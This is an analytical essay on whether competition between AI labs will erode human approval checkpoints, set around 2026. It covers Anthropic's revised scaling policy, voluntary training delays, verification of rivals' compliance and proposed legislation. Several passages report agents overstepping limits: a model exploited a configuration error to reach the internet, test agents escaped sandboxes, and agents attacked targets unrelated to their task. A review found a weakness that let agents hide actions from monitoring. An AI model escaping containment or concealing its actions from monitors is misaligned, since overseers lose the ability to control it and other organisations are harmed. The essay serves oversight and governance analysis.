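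Competition is therefore more likely to change which checkpoints a laboratory has than to remove them all. A laboratory could keep the reviews that protect its products while dropping the reviews that come before a dangerous release.

The premise that nobody can make every laboratory keep its checkpoints is a claim about present institutions. In the game, a penalty of more than 20 points for dropping checkpoints would make both laboratories keep them.

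### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest sign of this pressure so far is a change in Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. The pledge worked much like a blocking checkpoint on developing the company's most capable models.

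Anthropic's policy included an exception in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also publicly state the overall level of risk and urge the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says that Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. For "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress or have a similar effect in other sensitive fields, it promises to delay development in two situations:

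- Anthropic has a significant lead. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only for as long as it believes it still has that lead.
- All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

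The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the argument from the four premises, and it comes from a company that would prefer everyone to be careful.

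Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to competition. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the tests often left this unclear. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, a RAND report had found that the highest standard for protecting a model from theft was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

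The change is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for competitive pressure rather than giving way to a particular rival. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that the footnote had always made the old pledge conditional. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. A commenter on the online post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had also thought a pause unlikely, although the post itself said the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary one if safety procedures fell behind.

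Williams and Freund also point out that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause. They came to see the new policy as more honest, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Competition would then work through imitation, with each company citing the previous one's retreat to justify its own.

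People still have to approve Anthropic's decisions. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each risk report. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. But the standard they apply has changed. They were previously supposed to stop if the risk was too high, and now they may go ahead to stay competitive.

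The promise to delay while in the lead may also expire quickly. The policy asks outside reviewers to comment on risk reports within 30 days. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop work in the meantime, but if Anthropic did stop, a rival working at 6x would close a 180-day lead in that time. At 25x, closing it would take about a week.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It used that freedom in November, when it began a six-week delay to its next model's early training. A company powerless against competition could not have done this. But a company can withdraw a voluntary delay more easily than a pledge, and the July version of Anthropic's policy still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

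### Removing checks that no longer help

Laboratories drop some checks for reasons other than competition. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, advised researchers to "remove yourself as the bottleneck". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes the experience behind the advice. He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had missed, including some that affected each other.

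Karpathy limited the advice to work with objective measures and said that AI remained worse at anything "softer". He was also talking about prompting agents and choosing their next step, not about approving a result that could harm someone. A person doing work like his loses little by stepping aside, since the agent's success can be judged by the score. He would have had the same reason to step aside if he had no competitors.

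That suggests we can tell the two kinds of removal apart by asking whether the laboratory would still drop the check if it had no rivals. It would if the check catches nothing that software doesn't already catch. In the game between A and B, dropping such checks would cause no harm, and both laboratories would get 50 points whether they kept them or not.

By this test, Anthropic's change of policy was mainly a response to competition. Its policy includes a table comparing the company's own plans with what it thinks the industry needs. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic says the industry needs a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals. For its own part, it promises detailed records, testing and outside review, but does not guarantee the same level of safety. Anthropic evidently still thinks the stronger measures are needed.

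Most cases will be harder to classify, because a long period without corrections, the reason in Hendrycks's scenario, could mean either that the agents are reliable or that reviewers have stopped looking. Suppose that one plan in 20 has a serious flaw. A careful reviewer who spots 60% of flaws will reject about one plan in 33. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, will reject about one in 147. The same agents will look more than four times as reliable under the inattentive reviewer, so approval fatigue can make a useful checkpoint look unnecessary.

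A laboratory can test whether a checkpoint is still needed by planting errors and comparing how many human reviewers catch with how many software catches. Competition makes it tempting to skip that test. If the test takes a month and a rival will catch up in 12 days, the leading laboratory has a strong incentive to decide without testing that the checkpoint is no longer needed.

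## What could keep checkpoints in place

The argument that competition will remove checkpoints fails if any of its four premises is false. A laboratory that suffers heavily from its own accidents will keep some checkpoints whatever its rivals do. An agreement between laboratories, or a law, would let somebody make all of them keep their checkpoints. Companies and politicians tried or proposed all of these measures in 2026, but few required a person to approve research before it could continue.

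### Stopping after an accident

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. It fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some of the flaws had let the test agents escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet.

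OpenAI paused its most valuable work for those 11 days, until it was satisfied with the repairs, much as it would at a blocking checkpoint. This pause and the July shutdown of OpenAI's training service show that a leading laboratory can stop in the middle of a race when its agents do something alarming.

But managers who count only lost time could conclude from such a pause that routine checkpoints aren't worth having. An 11-day pause lasts as long as 11 one-day approvals, so a one-day checkpoint saves time only if it has more than a one-in-eleven chance of preventing the pause. If reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes that lead to accidents, more than 15% of the steps they review would have to contain one for the checkpoints to save time.

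That calculation counts OpenAI's lost training time but leaves out the effects on other organisations. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and whatever they spent on investigating it and repairing the damage isn't included.

Stopping after an accident is also an easier decision than keeping a routine check. Everybody knows that something has gone wrong, and managers have to decide only once. With a routine checkpoint, they have to keep it in place through hundreds of approvals at which nothing goes wrong, while people wonder why they are still waiting. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether routine checkpoints will last. They could even make routine checkpoints easier to drop, if managers come to believe that they can always stop later.

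### Delays that no accident forced

The delay to Anthropic's next model is better evidence that a laboratory will slow down for its own reasons. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

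The same delay would be much harder to accept with faster agents. In six weeks, a rival working at 2x does 84 days' worth of research, while one working at 25x does 1,050 days' worth, or almost three years. Anthropic would lose less than that, since it delayed only pretraining.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So the best outside evidence for this voluntary delay exists because of securities law.

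Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improves its software for detecting misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A laboratory that holds back a release loses sales, but it can still use the model itself. The models behind Anthropic's faster research were not available to the public, and three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, which cites METR's assessment. A laboratory could therefore keep a strict human checkpoint before every release, because customers would notice if it stopped checking its products, and remove the checkpoints inside its research, which hardly anyone outside would notice.

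Shareholders may make it harder for a company to accept delays. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic's founders have more protection than most managers because a special class of shares lets them largely run the company indefinitely, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Founders with that plan could use their control to protect a checkpoint from investors or to remove it.

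### Fourteen days before the next step

Anthropic also announced in November that, for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt.

This costs less than stopping, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose that research goes at speed a with the old model and at speed b with the new one. A wait of w days then sets the research back by:

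delay = w × (1 − a/b)

If the old model speeds up research 2x and the new one 3x, a 14-day wait delays research by 4.7 days. If the speedups are 10x and 50x, the delay is about 11 days. The delay can never be longer than the wait, however fast the models become.

The wait also limits how quickly AI can improve itself. If every model must wait 14 days before it helps build the next, the cycle can repeat at most 26 times a year. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six cycles.

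A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anybody has approved the model, so it isn't a checkpoint. But a company that already has a waiting period can add a checkpoint with little or no extra delay. If capability research can't use the new model for 14 days anyway, a ten-day review that starts on the first day doesn't hold the research up, and competition gives the company no reason to hurry the reviewers. The company would only need to add a rule that the wait continues until someone approves the model.

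Tech Trenches criticizes the exemption because Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research. The boundary can be unclear. For example, a better way of finding errors in agents' code makes the agents safer and also helps them build a more capable model. Amodei describes Anthropic's new measures as experiments, so the company could also end them if they proved too burdensome.

### Noticing the danger in time

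A laboratory may plan to become more careful once its AI reaches some threshold. It then has to notice when that happens.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

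In a 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the company's research speed and its position under the policy. The decision about the threshold became public before that report, in an amended prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders can't judge the forecast.

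METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Anthropic has acknowledged that it previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

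A check that begins only at such a threshold could therefore begin months late. Ordinary checkpoints avoid this problem because a laboratory that always requires approval before a full training run doesn't first have to work out how fast its research is going.

Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that people sign off on more of the work. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans in its policy for "eyes on everything", a form of monitoring in which the company records critical development activity and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

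### A rule for every laboratory

A laboratory that keeps its checkpoints while others drop theirs falls behind. If every laboratory has to keep them, none gains on the others, which removes the reason for dropping them in the game between A and B.

In the running example, a leader that needs eight approvals loses a 180-day lead in 12 days to a rival that needs two. If both need eight, the lead lasts as long as they keep the same pace. A rule that applies to both therefore removes the disadvantage of having more checkpoints than a rival.

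Each project still takes ten days instead of four, so a laboratory that runs one project after another finishes 36 a year instead of 91. Patients wait longer for treatments that the research might lead to, and companies wait longer for revenue. Alignment research also slows unless the rule exempts it.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show how powerful AI goes wrong. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

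He published the essay on 12 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
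2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and has begun working with them. Limits on the rate of progress require other companies to take part, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. This is presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

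In September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, though a sceptic quoted by Scientific American in June had said that Musk would never slow down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI research runs on, disagreed with the call, and so did President Trump. According to Parekh, Washington called the idea a hoax. The companies' support is encouraging but required little of them, because a company can welcome a general slowdown and still wait for others to begin.

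A rule for American companies would also leave out China. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is 180 to 365 days of research at human pace, and American laboratories have eight approvals per project while Chinese ones have two. If agents worked at 2.5 times human pace, the lead would last between 20 months and more than three years. At 50 times human pace, it would last 12 to 24 days. An agreement within one country could therefore provide useful time now, but a wider one would have to replace it as agents got faster.

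### Checking that rivals comply

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because a rival will always refuse.

A conditional promise can still work if the laboratories are able to see each other's behaviour. In the game, A gets 50 points if both keep their checkpoints and 70 if only A drops them. If B finds out in time and drops its own, A gets −10. Let x be the chance that B finds out in time. By cheating, A can expect:

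70(1 − x) − 10x = 70 − 80x

This is less than 50 if x is above one quarter. No court or fine is necessary, because B's response punishes A. B's threat is believable because B would be better off dropping its checkpoints once A had dropped its own. The calculation shows why Anthropic's condition depends so heavily on the word "verifiably".

How soon B has to find out depends on the speed of the agents. Suppose again that both laboratories have promised eight approvals per project and one secretly uses two. Before anyone notices, it gains the following number of days of research at human pace:

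| Time until discovery | Agents at 2.5x | Agents at 50x |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2 days | 105 days |
| One month | 9 days | 450 days |
| One year | 109 days | 5,475 days |

An annual audit might be enough if agents are slow, but a laboratory with agents working at 50x speed could do 15 years' worth of research between audits. Inspectors would have to be present continuously, which is a strong argument for the first step of Amodei's plan. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

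Anthropic's June essay explains why verification is hard even for a complete pause. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use chips with many other uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. An agreement also has to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The United States and the Soviet Union verified a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but building the necessary trust and infrastructure took decades.

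Checkpoints are harder to verify than a pause in one respect. An inspector can verify a pause by establishing that no training is going on, but under a checkpoint rule training continues, and the inspector has to establish that a person approved it first. A log can show when someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person read anything. Evaluators with access to the laboratory could test this by planting errors.

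The evaluators may not get that much access. Laboratories have secrets to protect, and thezvi says they have not given outsiders the full employee-like access they promised. Secrecy can also limit what outsiders learn, as when Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment, which was separate from the new programme. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

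Secrecy might hinder a checkpoint rule less than it hinders a study of research speed. A laboratory's rivals would need to learn only whether a person approved each full training run before it began, not why the laboratory's research is fast. An evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing what the run was for.

Confirming that a required approval came first would still depend on reliable records. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. If agents can hide their actions, neither the laboratory nor its evaluators can be sure that the agents waited for approval.

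### Approval by law

A law can punish a laboratory for dropping its checkpoints even if its rivals never find out. In the game, a penalty of just over 20 points would be enough to deter laboratories if the authorities caught every offender. A penalty of 25 points would work only if they caught more than 80% of offenders, and a penalty of 40 points only if they caught more than half.

The United States has so far relied mainly on companies to regulate themselves. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

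Amodei's November essay proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe its main elements, which differ in whether research would have to wait for anyone's approval:

| Proposed requirement | Would work wait for a person? |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment before a frontier model's training or internal use | It would wait for a document, though not necessarily for outside approval |
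| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training and release | Yes, if they had to clear a model in advance |
| Embedded evaluators | No, they would watch and report |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next | No, it would wait for a date |
| Safety standards that a model must meet before training or release continues | Yes, somebody would have to decide that it met them |

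The approvals would come only once or a few times per model, but each could take a long time. Suppose a new model requires research that would take humans 1,000 days, and agents working 50 times as fast finish it in 20. A 14-day test would reduce the overall speedup to 29x. If a backlog meant that testing took 90 days, the speedup would fall to 9x. A government that wanted such a law to last would need enough testers to keep the queue short, because long delays would give companies a good argument for repealing it.

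Thezvi doubts that the tests would stop much. The major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers, and a company determined to satisfy a weak standard could write its risk report to fit it. He points out that Anthropic has one framework for complying with California's AI law and a separate policy of its own. Companies could similarly obtain a formal approval to meet a legal requirement while making the important decisions elsewhere.

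Other critics want to go further, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause because such AI could bring benefits, he believes it can be safe, and he thinks authoritarian states might build it first. A ban would make the checkpoint budget irrelevant for the most capable models, since nobody could lawfully build them.

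None of Amodei's proposals would directly require approval inside an ordinary project. The sycophancy agents could choose their question, run their pilots and merge their code without passing a legal checkpoint. Their method would reach the testers only if it were used in the next frontier model.

A credible test at the end could still give laboratories a reason to keep earlier checkpoints. If rejection delayed a developer by 90 days, a one-day checkpoint at which reviewers caught 60% of flaws would save time as long as at least 2% of the steps they reviewed contained a flaw that would lead to rejection. If rejection led only to an 11-day pause, the threshold would be 15%. The incentive disappears if developers learn that the testers approve everything.
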